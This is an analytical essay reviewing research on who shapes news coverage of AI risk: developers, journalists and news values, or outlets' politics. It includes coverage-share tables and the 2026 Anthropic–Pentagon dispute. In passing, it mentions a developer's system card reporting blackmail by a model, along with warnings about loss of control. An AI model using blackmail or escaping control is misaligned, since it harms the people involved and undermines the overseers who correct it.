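The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* calls one of the most prevalent mechanisms "narrative capture" and defines it as attempts to influence the position or decisions of public officials and regulations. The paper itself uses that definition for a different category, direct influence on policy. "Epistemic & Discourse Influence" is the category that concerns the press, and it covers publicity campaigns, hype, sponsored research and similar efforts to shape what the public hears.

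The choice of articles affects the totals. Members of a private discussion forum had shared 25 of them, from a set deliberately focused on regulation and the control of narratives. The other 75 were Reuters stories from periods around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. The forum's articles contained an average of 3.2 mechanisms each, and the Reuters stories 2.3. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum's articles but 3% of the Reuters stories. Even the Reuters search favoured certain stories, because it kept only those with headlines containing a listed word, such as "openai", "musk", "ceo" or "regulat".

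The labels also required considerable judgement. Two people read each article independently and settled their differences by discussion. They had initially chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. One disagreement was over whether a partnership between the French developer Mistral and a German defence start-up amounted to economic coercion of the government. They decided that only explicit threats should count and dropped the label.

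The main difficulty in using the study to judge who leads the press is that its instances can include articles that expose corporate influence. If Reuters reports that a company lobbied against a law, the study counts an instance of capture, even though the journalist exposed the lobbying. A large total could therefore come from a compliant press or a vigilant one. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say that it does not establish causal effects on regulation. They base their statement that mainstream coverage is "consistently aligned with Big Tech" on earlier research, chiefly the two counts of quotations.

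The arguments they identified are mostly about rules, competitiveness and national advantage, so these arguments are evidence of how companies and sympathetic governments talk about regulation in the news. They are much weaker evidence about warnings like Amodei's.

### Which developers get the coverage

Few of these studies separate one developer from another. CARMA does, but it sells media monitoring and measurement and has a commercial interest in the idea that companies can manage their coverage. Its *Hype, hope or harm*, the source of the 2025 figures, is aimed at communications leaders and used 12,000 articles from 500 major outlets in 37 markets. CARMA followed it with *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), which used 6,006 articles from 45 markets.

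| Share of coverage | 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, among companies | 22% | 21% |
| Anthropic, among companies | 4% | 17% |
| Sam Altman, among AI leaders | 33% | 28% |
| Elon Musk, among AI leaders | 27% | 30% |
| Dario Amodei, among AI leaders | 4% | 17% |

Warnings about risk do not alone determine how much coverage a developer receives. In 2025, Anthropic discussed extreme risk more consistently than any other company that the Future of Life Institute assessed, yet it received less than a fifth of OpenAI's coverage. OpenAI's product was far better known. ChatGPT appeared in 36% of the AI coverage that CARMA analysed, and Anthropic's Claude in 4%. DeepSeek, whose chief executive rarely speaks in public, was second with 19%. A product launch can evidently attract enormous coverage without an executive to promote it, although the launch was still the company's choice.

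Anthropic's rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. Sanchis attributes it to the company's clashes with the US government over export controls and the military use of AI, and notes that Anthropic had not changed its message. On that account, the conflict gave journalists a reason to report what the company had been telling them for years. Someone who thinks developers lead the coverage could reply that Anthropic chose to take a public stand. But the dispute also depended on the government's actions, which Anthropic did not control.

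Sanchis also reports that in the first half of 2026, chief executives made up 30% of the people commenting on AI in the news and other senior executives 25%, compared with 22% for regulators and 14% for academics. (The report's summary says that chief executives were almost half, which is closer to the 43% that CARMA gave for 2025 than to the 30%.) These executives did not all work for AI developers. Being in the majority did not give executives control over the tone of the coverage. Negative coverage rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, and 52% of the articles that connected chief executives with layoffs were negative, although many executives tried to talk about retraining and productivity instead.

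### Being quoted and setting the agenda

Most of this evidence shows who appears in the news, not why the story was written. Reporters normally ask a company to respond to an accusation. If ten newspapers cover a lawsuit against a developer and print its denial, the company appears in ten stories it didn't want. More investigative reporting on AI companies could therefore raise the industry's share of quotations.

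One of Barakat's examples shows how this can happen. The New York Times reported that a judge had dismissed a lawsuit by Musk's company X against a group that researches online hate. The article quoted the group's chief executive, then turned to Musk's other lawsuits. Barakat reasonably objects that it left out the growing restrictions on such research. But a ruling against Musk's company prompted the story, and a tally of names would still count it as attention to Musk.

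The same counts can also miss a developer's influence. A reporter might take the subject of an article from a system card and then interview only university researchers. The article would look independent in a count of sources, even though the developer had prompted it. The British figure for pegs avoids part of this problem but leaves out announcements that no journalist used.

Research on climate news offers a better design. Wetts (2020), in *In climate news, statements from large businesses and opponents of climate action*, used plagiarism-detection software to search newspaper articles for text from 1,768 press releases by businesses, government bodies and advocacy groups. Because Wetts started with the releases, she could also identify those the newspapers did not pick up. The sample was about a fifth of the climate change releases that the distribution service PR Newswire carried between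 1985 and 2013, according to the accompanying dataset, *Whose Messages Make the News on Climate* (Wetts, 2020). The newspapers were the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and USA Today, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

The newspapers covered about 16% of the releases from business coalitions and trade associations, against about 9% of those from other types of organisation, according to Brown University (2020). Releases from large businesses also received coverage much more often than average. The newspapers cited about 14% of the releases opposing climate action and 7% of those supporting it, according to Courthouse News' *Opponents of Climate Action Get More News Coverage Than Supporters, Study Finds*. Only a tenth of the sample opposed action, so the 14% is roughly 25 releases.

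The results support a modest form of the view that companies lead the coverage. Business sources were more likely to be covered, but about five in six releases from business coalitions got no coverage in the three newspapers. The opponents' success may be due more to journalists than to corporate power. Courthouse News describes it as a failure of "both-sides" journalism, the habit of balancing one position with its opposite, which makes a rare dissenting statement unusually useful to a reporter.

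AI developers might influence coverage more than the climate lobby did, because thousands of organisations can comment on climate policy but few can test an unreleased model. A match between a press release and an article shows that the journalist used the company's words, but the newspaper might have covered the subject that day without the release. To find out how often AI developers prompt coverage of risk, a researcher would need a complete, dated record of their warnings and test reports, including those that no outlet mentioned.

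## The view that journalists and events decide

The newspapers that Wetts studied ignored most climate press releases, even those from business coalitions. On the view that journalists and events decide AI coverage, the press usually ignores AI companies' messages too. Editors pick stories that contain conflict, harm or scale. Reporters then call people who disagree with the company, and some reporters uncover harms that no company would announce. A developer's warning can still make the front page, but mainly because it has the qualities editors already look for.

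People who hold this view can accept that developers are constantly in the news, but they doubt that companies can increase coverage of a subject just by talking about it more. They also expect the press to rank the dangers of AI differently than developers do, since journalists who choose their own stories will follow lawsuits, elections and scandals as well as product launches.

### News values

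A news value is a feature of a story that makes journalists select it. Galtung and Ruge published the classic list in 1965, and researchers have revised it many times since. Yan and Kroon (2025), in *Limited corporate influence on social media news*, use six news values that matter for companies: surprise (something is unexpected), controversy (people openly disagree about it), scope (the number of people, organisations or regions affected), positive consequences, negative consequences, and the presence of a well-known person.

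A warning from an AI developer can have several of these qualities at once. Amodei is famous, and his essay described a threat to everyone and the prospect of millions of deaths. A safeguard that works as intended has little to report beyond its positive consequences. Yan and Kroon summarise research on corporate press releases by Schafraad and co-authors, who found that the press was more likely to use a release if it involved surprise, controversy or negative consequences, while positive consequences could make this less likely. The same preference for large stakes may explain the early British headlines about generative AI that Nielsen describes, which swung between solutions to society's problems and warnings of imminent danger.

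News values could therefore explain why developers' warnings get coverage, even if journalists don't defer to developers. But these values also give a developer who wants attention a reason to talk about danger. When an alarming test result makes the news, both the editor's judgement and the company's publicity may have contributed.

### A test with 295 companies

To see whether companies can push a topic into the news, Yan and Kroon collected tweets from 2021. They found 295 companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies by revenue, that had a verified and active Twitter account. They gathered everything these accounts posted that year, including the many tweets that no journalist took up. They also chose 16 US outlets with at least a million followers each and collected the outlets' tweets that named any of the companies. After cleaning, they had 199,273 tweets, 161,135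 from companies and 38,138 from outlets.

Topic-modelling software grouped tweets with similar meanings into 172 topics, the largest of which were COVID-19 vaccines, Netflix films and new kinds of car. To check that the topics made sense, the researchers inserted an unrelated word among each topic's top ten terms and asked two students to find it, which they did every time. About half of the tweets fitted no topic and were left out of the analysis, so the study may miss companies' most distinctive messages.

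A language model was then used to code up to five typical tweets for each topic in each month. A news value counted as present if at least three of them showed it. The model's coding matched that of human coders well on every value except surprise, which the first author checked by hand. Surprise characterised only one topic, deliveries, in a single month.

Companies and outlets favoured very different topics. The table gives the share of each group's tweets on topics with a particular news value.

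| News value of the topic | Companies' tweets | Outlets' tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Positive consequences | 30.5% | 14.4% |
| Scope | 22.0% | 48.6% |
| Negative consequences | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Well-known person | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Controversy | 1.9% | 20.6% |
| None of the six | 56.1% | 29.6% |

The main analysis was a multilevel time-series model, which predicts the number of news tweets about a topic on a given day:

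news today = a + b₁ × companies yesterday + b₂ × companies today + b₃ × news yesterday + topic and day effects

"Companies" and "news" stand for the number of tweets about the topic from each group. The last term accounts for differences in coverage between topics and between days. The coefficient b₁ tests for agenda building, because yesterday's corporate tweets came before today's news.

Yan and Kroon estimated that for every 100 extra corporate tweets about a topic, news outlets posted about 2.2 more tweets about it the same day (b₂ = 0.022) and about 0.7 fewer the next day (b₁ = −0.007). The link with the outlets' own earlier coverage was far stronger, with 100 extra news tweets followed by about 51 more the next day (b₃ = 0.506).

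Yan and Kroon next added the news values to their analysis. A controversial topic received 0.208 more news tweets a day than others, or about one more every five days. The figure was 0.172 for negative consequences and 0.142 for scope, while the other three values made no detectable difference. When they instead counted how many of the values a topic had, each one added 0.072 tweets a day. They had also expected companies to have more success with newsworthy topics, but found no sign of this.

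They conclude that news values shape the outlets' agenda and that companies have little influence on it. The evidence for the first conclusion is weaker, because adding news values to the model raised the share of variation it explained only from 30.6% to 31.6%. The typical tweets used to determine a topic's news values may also have included the outlets' own. A topic could then count as controversial because outlets had reported a quarrel, even though controversy was supposed to predict that coverage.

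The negative coefficient is tiny and does not show that corporate publicity discourages press coverage. A company may keep promoting a product after reporters have stopped covering it. News values did not explain the negative link either, because the estimate stayed at −0.007 when the researchers included them, although it was no longer statistically significant.

The same-day link is harder to dismiss. Reporters may have picked up corporate messages within hours, or companies and reporters may have reacted to the same event. Daily totals cannot distinguish the two, so Yan and Kroon suggest hourly data. The distinction matters for AI because the Astra story spread between outlets in less than a day, and any influence that fast would appear in b₂, not b₁.

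The result may not apply to AI developers for other reasons too. The data predate ChatGPT, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was in the Fortune 500. A burger chain's tweet about a new menu is also very different from a system card that reports blackmail by a model. Few of the companies' tweets concerned anything harmful, so the study provides little evidence about firms that announce dangers in their own products. It also counted only news tweets that named a company, so it missed outlets that took up a company's topic without mentioning the company. The study is good evidence that ordinary firms cannot raise coverage just by posting often, but weak evidence about how a rare and alarming document affects coverage when it comes from the only company able to test the model.

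### Other voices in the same story

Journalists also decide who else to quote in an article. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three trained students recorded whether each article emphasised benefits or costs, counting risks, difficulties and failures as costs. They also noted whether the people cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Those with a stake included developers, vendors and university researchers talking about their own systems.

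| People cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake, and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake appeared in 80% of the articles but were the only sources in just 25%. Counts of quotations like Barakat's are therefore compatible with a good deal of outside comment. Articles that cited former employees, politicians or activists were the most critical. Only eight of the 208 articles cited an activist, and seven of those eight emphasised costs.

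Vicsek and colleagues read the articles that emphasised costs despite citing only people with a stake, and found that the journalists had added their own negative opinions. Among articles with only such sources, 38% of those in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

The difference between 71% and 12% does not measure the effect of calling a critic, because the choice of story may determine both the sources and the tone. A reporter covering a new product will call its maker, and one covering a scandal will look for former employees. The Journal also published nearly half of the articles and was the most positive of the three newspapers.

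What the articles criticized is better evidence that journalists were making their own choices. More than half mentioned AI's technical shortcomings, which vendors had no reason to advertise. About a quarter discussed power and regulation, and a quarter discussed bias and inequality. Complaints that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common than grand promises, which were scarce and usually limited to a sentence or two from someone in the industry. One New York Times article presented IBM's Watson, once a symbol of technological progress, as a cautionary example of hype. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

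Those articles come from a lull in AI coverage, which by the researchers' count had peaked in the three newspapers in 2019 and surged only in 2023, after ChatGPT. *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, by Nguyen and Hekman, found that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo had already been growing more critical of AI before that surge.

Journalists tend to describe their work as independent. For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2026) interviewed 18 journalists from various Chinese news organisations, who rejected the label "media hype" and called their coverage balanced. The interviews are useful evidence of how these journalists see their role, but few people in any profession would describe their own work as hype. *AI Hype in Journalism* (2026), the introduction to a special issue of *Digital Journalism*, traces hype to journalism's norms and working conditions as well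 as to the industry's rhetoric. If so, a newsroom could exaggerate the promise or danger of AI without a developer's influence.

A newsroom can also be critical and still accept an assumption that suits developers. In the study that the University of Manchester summarises, João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. All three newspapers portrayed governments, companies, experts and citizens as struggling over AI, and comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common. Magalhães and Smit call this a "mediated technological drama", which journalists take part in as well as narrate.

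Yet all three newspapers also presented AI's arrival as something nobody could prevent, even if its course was uncertain. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists could have given more space to people who want to resist the way companies are introducing AI. Amodei later made a similar claim, that stopping development is untenable. Journalists may not have got the assumption from developers, since politicians and investors have also talked about AI as unstoppable. But counting critical articles is not enough to show that coverage is independent, because a reporter can attack a company's conduct without questioning the assumption most useful to it.

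Some coverage begins with reporting that no company invited. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) cites journalists' investigations of the Dutch child benefit scandal and of COMPAS, an American algorithm for predicting whether offenders will commit further crimes. Both investigations concerned systems already in use, whereas developers often publish forecasts about future models. Specialist reporters now cover the developers full time. On *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, host Kevin Frazier credits two of them, from NBC News and The Information, with scoops that help lawmakers and regulators keep up with the field (Drew, 2026). A scoop can expose what a company wanted to hide, but some exclusives, like the Journal's interview about Astra, come from the company itself.

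### Academics in the Swedish debate

Outsiders may also raise a danger in the press before any reporter calls them. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied who argues about AI on the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers. They found 318 pieces from January 2000 to October 2023 that mentioned AI, and kept the 74 that were really about it. Academics wrote 31 of these, people from industry 15, politicians 14 and non-governmental organisations 10. Industry and academic authors co-wrote the other four.

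Three native speakers with doctorates then judged whether a risk was central to each argument. They classed concrete, present problems, such as racial bias in police facial recognition, as short-term risks, and hypothetical or existential ones as long-term. Thirty-one pieces centred on short-term risks, 11 centred on long-term risks, and 32 did not make risk central.

Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term risk, and industry authors on their own wrote one. Politicians and non-governmental organisations wrote none. But a single mathematician wrote four of the academics' pieces, and the computer scientists wrote about short-term risks or no risks at all. One article on long-term risk accused the leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette, a message the companies are unlikely to have placed themselves.

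Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite, rather than a political one, leads the debate. But who writes the articles is an imperfect guide to who leads the debate, because an academic may be responding to something a company did. The number of opinion pieces rose sharply from January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, initiated by the Swedish-born physicist Max Tegmark, calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Writers could respond to both events, but only the product launch was OpenAI's choice. The view that events decide coverage therefore leaves open how many of those events came from developers.

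The study also has limits as evidence about the press. Opinion editors choose among arguments that other people submit, so their pages do not show how reporters select news. The three readers divided the articles among themselves, so nobody measured how often they would have agreed. In the published breakdown by risk, the counts for every group except academics differ from the stated totals by one or two articles. These limits do not change the finding that most of the warnings about existential danger came from universities, but that finding concerns 11 articles in one country.

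### Which dangers the press covers

A much larger sample makes it possible to compare the dangers in the news with those that developers emphasise. Allaham and colleagues collected English-language articles about AI published by national outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. They downloaded 42,853 articles; paywalls and dead links blocked most of the rest. They then used the language model GPT-4o to find articles that described effects of AI and to list the negative effects. It identified 47,731 negative effects in 16,312 articles.

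Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 of these articles by hand, and the model then labelled the rest. An article could contain several types of risk, so the shares below do not add up to 100%.

| Type of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | job losses, election misinformation |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | privacy, discrimination, copyright |
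| Cognitive | 14.2% | over-reliance, harm to mental health |
| Content safety | 8.29% | child abuse material, hate speech |
| Existential | 7.24% | loss of control, human extinction |
| Environmental | 1.86% | energy and water use |

Economic risks alone appeared in about 25% of the articles, and deception and manipulation in 18.5%. Existential risk appeared in roughly 1,200 articles, less than 3% of all those downloaded. Other studies found similar main subjects. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's societal and economic effects. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established US media, identified disinformation, jobs, bias, environmental costs and existential risk as the main fears that year, but did not rank them by share.

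The lower half of the table is less reliable than the top. The model sometimes confused categories, and the researchers kept only the six of 12 broad categories that it recognised reasonably well. The gap of about one percentage point between content safety and existential risk could easily be an error. A more serious problem for a comparison with developers is that instructions for building biological weapons count as content safety. Amodei's warning about bioterrorism would therefore fall outside the existential category, although it concerns mass death. The 7.24% figure understates how often the press covers extreme risk, by an unknown amount.

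Even so, the press and the most outspoken developers seem to have different priorities. Hostile AI systems and mass killing are prominent in Amodei's essay, while the press wrote much more about jobs, elections, privacy and discrimination. Allaham and colleagues interpret this as the press favouring dangers that are already visible over those that public figures emphasise. They started with a classification that other researchers had based on the policies of 16 companies and eight governments, and found 16 kinds of risk in the news that were missing from it. These included harm to mental health, over-reliance on AI, damage to the environment and existential risk. But several chief executives had discussed existential risk in public, so corporate policies are a poor record of what developers say.

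This kind of mismatch counts against the idea that the press adopts developers' priorities roughly in proportion. The editors in Whitney and Becker's experiment did something similar with a news agency's file. If reporters treated developers' statements the same way, extreme risk should take up a similar share of the news and of those statements. An average across thousands of articles about workplaces, courts and elections suggests that most reporters were getting their subjects elsewhere.

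But developers could be responsible for much of the coverage of a danger even if it ranks low. Suppose 7% of the articles mentioned existential risk, but only 2% would have done so without developers' warnings. Most of the coverage of that danger would then be due to developers, even though it came fifth. Adding together nearly three years of articles also hides any burst of attention after a particular warning. And the two lists overlap, because mass unemployment is among Amodei's dangers and economic harm is the press's largest concern. A proper comparison would require sorting developers' statements and news articles into the same categories, which nobody has done.

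Environmental damage appeared in under 2% of the articles, which fits this view of the press badly. Amodei's list of dangers omits it, so a press that often covered what developers leave out might have been expected to cover it. Allaham and colleagues found its rarity perplexing, given how politically contested climate policy is.

Differences between countries suggest that local newsrooms and events have some influence. Existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the articles in Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7% in North America, where most of the leading developers are based. The share of articles mentioning content safety ranged from 6.2% in Asia to 15.6% in the Middle East. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a follow-up by the same team, found statistically significant differences between countries for every category except privacy and security. Developers' essays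 and reports reach journalists in all these places, so these publications alone cannot explain the differences.

The regions were also strikingly similar, with societal risks ranking first and legal risks second in every one. Allaham and colleagues suggest two possible causes, the technology industry's influence and a shared sense of what is newsworthy, but they cannot distinguish between the two with their data. They sampled only English-language articles that were free to read, which may make the countries look more alike than they are. Within countries, the mix of risks also varied with the outlet's political leaning.

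## The view that an outlet's politics decides

Another view, based on those differences within countries, is that an outlet's politics decides what kind of danger it portrays AI as. On this view, developers may choose the day of an announcement and supply the facts, and editors may pick it for its conflict or scale, but a conservative site and a progressive one will turn it into different risk stories. The view therefore treats an outlet's politics as a better explanation of its coverage than the developer's wording.

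Complaints about training data, the text AI models learn from, illustrate the idea with two dangers that are not on Amodei's list. Some right-wing American outlets have reported that ChatGPT may give answers skewed against conservatives because it learned from Wikipedia, and some left-wing outlets that far-right sources in the data lead chatbots to produce hate speech.

People who hold this view expect outlets with similar politics to stress similar dangers and blame similar people, and left and right outlets to differ even when their reporters work from the same document. The view would be hard to defend if both sides described a developer's warning in the same terms, or if outlets on one side differed from each other as much as from outlets on the other.

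### Which dangers American outlets stress

The most detailed evidence is in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the follow-up by Allaham's team. They used much the same method and period as before, but covered only the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that reported at least one harm from AI, and it summarised each harm in a sentence.

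The researchers classified the harms using a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks into seven broad categories. "Malicious actors and misuse" covers people who use AI for disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons or fraud. "Socioeconomic and environmental" includes job losses, concentrated power, weak regulation and pollution. The researchers labelled 300 harms by hand, and GPT-4o's labels matched theirs well (an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would be perfect). But the instructions in the paper's appendix list 32 other categories and define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. Outsiders therefore cannot check exactly how the model sorted the harms.

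The researchers compared outlets' politics only in the United States, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website whose reviewers place each outlet at one point on a left-right scale. The 7,983 American articles came from 69 sites. Left-centre sites published 53% of them, right-centre sites 23%, left sites 12%, and right sites and "least biased" sites 6% each. The table compares the two ends of the scale. An article could report several types of risk.

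| Type of risk | Left sites | Right sites |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

The researchers conclude that right-wing outlets stress misuse most and left-wing outlets stress socioeconomic and environmental risks most. The evidence is much stronger for the right-wing outlets. Among left-wing outlets, the two categories are half a percentage point apart, or about five articles. Right-centre sites wrote about socioeconomic and environmental risks more than any other group (40.2%), so coverage of these risks does not simply increase from right to left.

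Left-wing and right-wing outlets often described different victims even when they reported the same type of risk. On discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-wing outlets reported that mortgage algorithms discriminated against applicants of colour, and that police had wrongly arrested Porscha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, after a facial recognition error. On misuse, right-wing outlets feared that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets feared that AI would "push far-right agenda on social media". These phrases may not be the outlets' own, because the researchers worked from GPT-4o's summaries, so the choice of culprits and victims is better evidence of political framing than the exact words.

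The researchers found no politicised language in coverage of AI safety failures, the category that includes loss of control, but the emphasis differed. Right-wing outlets concentrated on models powerful enough to cause mass harm or extinction, and left-wing outlets on models that work badly or have weak safeguards. Right-wing coverage of this subject sounds more like Amodei. But the paper supports the contrast with a few examples and does not measure how common each kind of story was.

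### What the ratings group together

A single rating for each outlet can hide what the outlet writes about. Forbes, Fortune and Fox Business supplied about 93% of the right-centre articles, so the group's focus on economic risk may reflect business journalism more than moderate conservatism. Over a quarter of the articles classed as American and "least biased" came from CNA, a Singaporean outlet.

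The right-wing group is small, at roughly 460 articles, and five sites published more than 90% of them. A quarter came from NewsBusters, which the conservative Media Research Center runs to expose what it regards as liberal bias in the media. Such a site is likely to complain about biased chatbots, and those complaints would raise the right's figures for misuse and discrimination even if other conservative outlets rarely made them. The five sites do not include Fox News, which reaches far more people than any of them.

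Raters also disagree about outlets' politics. *The explanation makes sense* (2026), a study of how language models classify news, lists Forbes as a centrist outlet. Forbes published 836 of the American articles, so moving it from the right-centre group to the centre would almost halve the former and nearly triple the latter.

The differences between the groups are statistically significant, but they leave most of the variation between articles unexplained. Dividing the chi-square statistic, which the researchers used to test each difference, by the number of articles gives the share of variation that the ratings account for:

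- socioeconomic and environmental risks: 34.89 / 7,983 = 0.4%
- malicious actors and misuse: 84.87 / 7,983 = 1.1%
- discrimination and toxicity: 116.52 / 7,983 = 1.5%

Low figures are expected when articles differ in so many ways and one of the most distinctive groups is so small. A regular reader of right-wing sites would still read about noticeably different dangers. But the figures make it hard to argue that politics decides which risks the American press as a whole covers. They also cannot show whether politics matters more than developers' wording, because the researchers did not measure it.

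An outlet's country sometimes mattered more than its politics. The share of articles on socioeconomic and environmental risk ranged from 25% in Israel to 45% in South Africa, a wider gap than between any two political groups in the United States, though the Israeli and South African samples were small. In their earlier study, Allaham and colleagues found the largest political differences in Europe. In the Middle East, left-centre and right-wing outlets both stressed societal risks more than right-centre outlets did, so the differences there did not follow a simple left-right divide.

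### Fox News and "woke AI"

Fox News is largely missing from that comparison, but Hansen (2026), in *Woke AI is a big threat to free speech*, examines how the network has discussed AI risk since the release of ChatGPT. Hansen designed a version of discourse analysis for the study, a close reading of how texts present a subject and which unquestioned assumptions they contain.

Hansen finds that Fox's coverage of AI risk mainly presents AI as a Chinese threat to the nation, a means for "the Left" to impose its ideology, or a danger that individuals are responsible for handling themselves. Hansen calls the combination a "red-techno scare", a modern form of anti-communism, and argues that it makes fewer government responses seem legitimate. For example, if the main danger is that China will win, slowing American companies down would seem to make it worse.

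A 2026 AI newsletter from Fox News fits much of this description. Its top stories were about a "hard-left network" behind protests against data centres, China's efforts to overtake the United States, and how ChatGPT had earlier named Trump alongside Putin as a threat to democracy. Ilana Berger of Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, found similar claims on Fox's television programmes, where presenters blamed left-wing activists for opposition to data centres and some accused the opponents of links to China. Media Matters selects examples to criticise Fox, so its article shows that the pattern exists but not how common it is.

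Hansen's study supports the view that politics shapes the framing of AI risk, but it covers only Fox, so it cannot show that Fox differs from its rivals. The study also has an openly political purpose, since Hansen proposes another way of talking about AI that centres on human flourishing.

Amodei's essay also warns about China, and Altman has appealed to American leadership. Fox may therefore have come to present China as a threat through its own politics, through politicians, or partly through developers. The complaint about "woke AI" is better evidence that an outlet's politics decides its coverage, because developers have little reason to publicize it.

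### Liberal and conservative attitudes to AI

Angela Yi, Shreyans Goenka and Mario Pandelaere compared how favourable 7,840 articles from liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning American outlets were to AI. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talks about artificial intelligence* (2023) describes their study, *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*. The liberal-leaning outlets were more averse to AI, and a further analysis linked this to their greater concern that AI would magnify social biases.

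That seems to conflict with the six-country study, in which right-wing sites wrote about discrimination more often. This is probably because the two sides mean different things by bias. Liberal outlets worry about harm to minorities, while conservative sites worry about hostility to conservatives. The later study also covers the 2024 arguments over Gemini's images, which came after Yi, Goenka and Pandelaere published.

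A similar division appeared in South Korea. Mikyung Chang of Korea University compared the conservative newspaper Chosun Ilbo with the progressive Hankyoreh over the seven months after the release of ChatGPT (Chang, 2024, *Does the Media's Partisanship Influence News Coverage on Artificial Intelligence Issues?*). Two trained coders sorted 584 articles into a "development" frame, about economic growth and a better quality of life, or a "crisis" frame, about risks and ethical problems. Dolan (2025), *Media coverage of artificial intelligence split along political lines, study finds*, summarised the research for the psychology news site PsyPost.

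Chosun Ilbo mostly used the development frame, while Hankyoreh was more likely to use the crisis frame. Hankyoreh often wrote about fake news, privacy and job losses, and called for regulation. Comparing two newspapers is a weak test of whether politics decides coverage, because they also differ in their staff, readers and advertisers. Using only two frames also groups quite different stories together, such as one about plagiarism and one about human extinction.

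Chang's results are compatible with the idea that OpenAI's ChatGPT led both newspapers to cover generative AI, and that each newspaper's politics then shaped how it did so. But Chang selected only articles about AI, so the sample cannot show how much ChatGPT increased coverage in either newspaper.

*Recognize the bias?* (2024) examined 451 articles about facial recognition from 23 American outlets and also concluded that partisanship influenced coverage. The frames it studied ranged from surveillance and bias to the technology's value as a solution. But most companies that sell facial recognition do not train leading AI models, so the study provides little evidence about developers like OpenAI or Anthropic.

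### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026, a developer's own statements became central to a partisan conflict. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Straight Arrow News' *Hegseth blacklists Anthropic from military business after Pentagon dispute* reports that President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which cut it off from military business.

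Straight Arrow News published its story with a comparison of 215 sources by Ground News, which groups coverage by political leaning. Outlets on the left described Anthropic as "standing firm" against "autonomous killer drones", while those on the right emphasised the needs of "modern warfare" and suggested that the company was "poking for exceptions". AllSides' *Anthropic Faced With DOD Ultimatum Over Government Usage* (2026), written by human editors, found a related difference. Bloomberg, which AllSides places left of centre, linked the dispute to doubts about the legality of American strikes on alleged drug boats. A writer in the conservative Washington Times described technology executives as trying to control lawful military missions.

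Ground News nevertheless listed almost the same facts for left, centre and right. All three lists named the threatened penalties and included Amodei's statement that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept the demands. So his words reached readers across the political spectrum, perhaps through a shared news agency report, but with different descriptions of who was behaving badly.

Outlets also had more than one Anthropic message to choose from. The Council on Foreign Relations quotes Amodei saying the company's "strong preference" was to continue serving the department and "our warfighters", with its two safeguards in place. That is more conciliatory than the phrases Ground News picked out on either side.

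Some partisan outlets went well beyond the original dispute over weapons and surveillance. MRC Free Speech America (2026), another Media Research Center project, used the dispute to test whether chatbots were patriotic, and complained that Claude would not take a clear side and drew on sources such as PBS and the Washington Post. This turned the dispute into a story about liberal bias in chatbots, as the political view predicts. On the other side, The New Republic's *Hegseth Furious as Anthropic Refuses to Bend to Pentagon's AI Demands* mocked officials for complaining, and quoted a Pentagon spokesman who blamed "leftists in the media" for a false story.

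Conservative outlets did not all side with the Pentagon. The American Conservative's *The Big Problem with Anthropic's 'AI Safety' Brand* suggested that the company's stand was marketing aimed at liberals, but its main objection was that Anthropic was helping intelligence agencies with surveillance. The Washington Examiner (2026) published one opinion piece calling public relations the "real autonomous weapon" in the dispute and another warning that the Pentagon's strategy could backfire. In The Free Press, economist Tyler Cowen's *In the Pentagon Battle with Anthropic, We All Lose* (2026) argued that Hegseth was endangering the informal principles that had governed relations between AI companies and the government. Editors often publish opinion pieces that disagree with one another, so these articles are weaker evidence about news reporting, but they show that an outlet's rating can be a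 poor guide to its position on a particular company.

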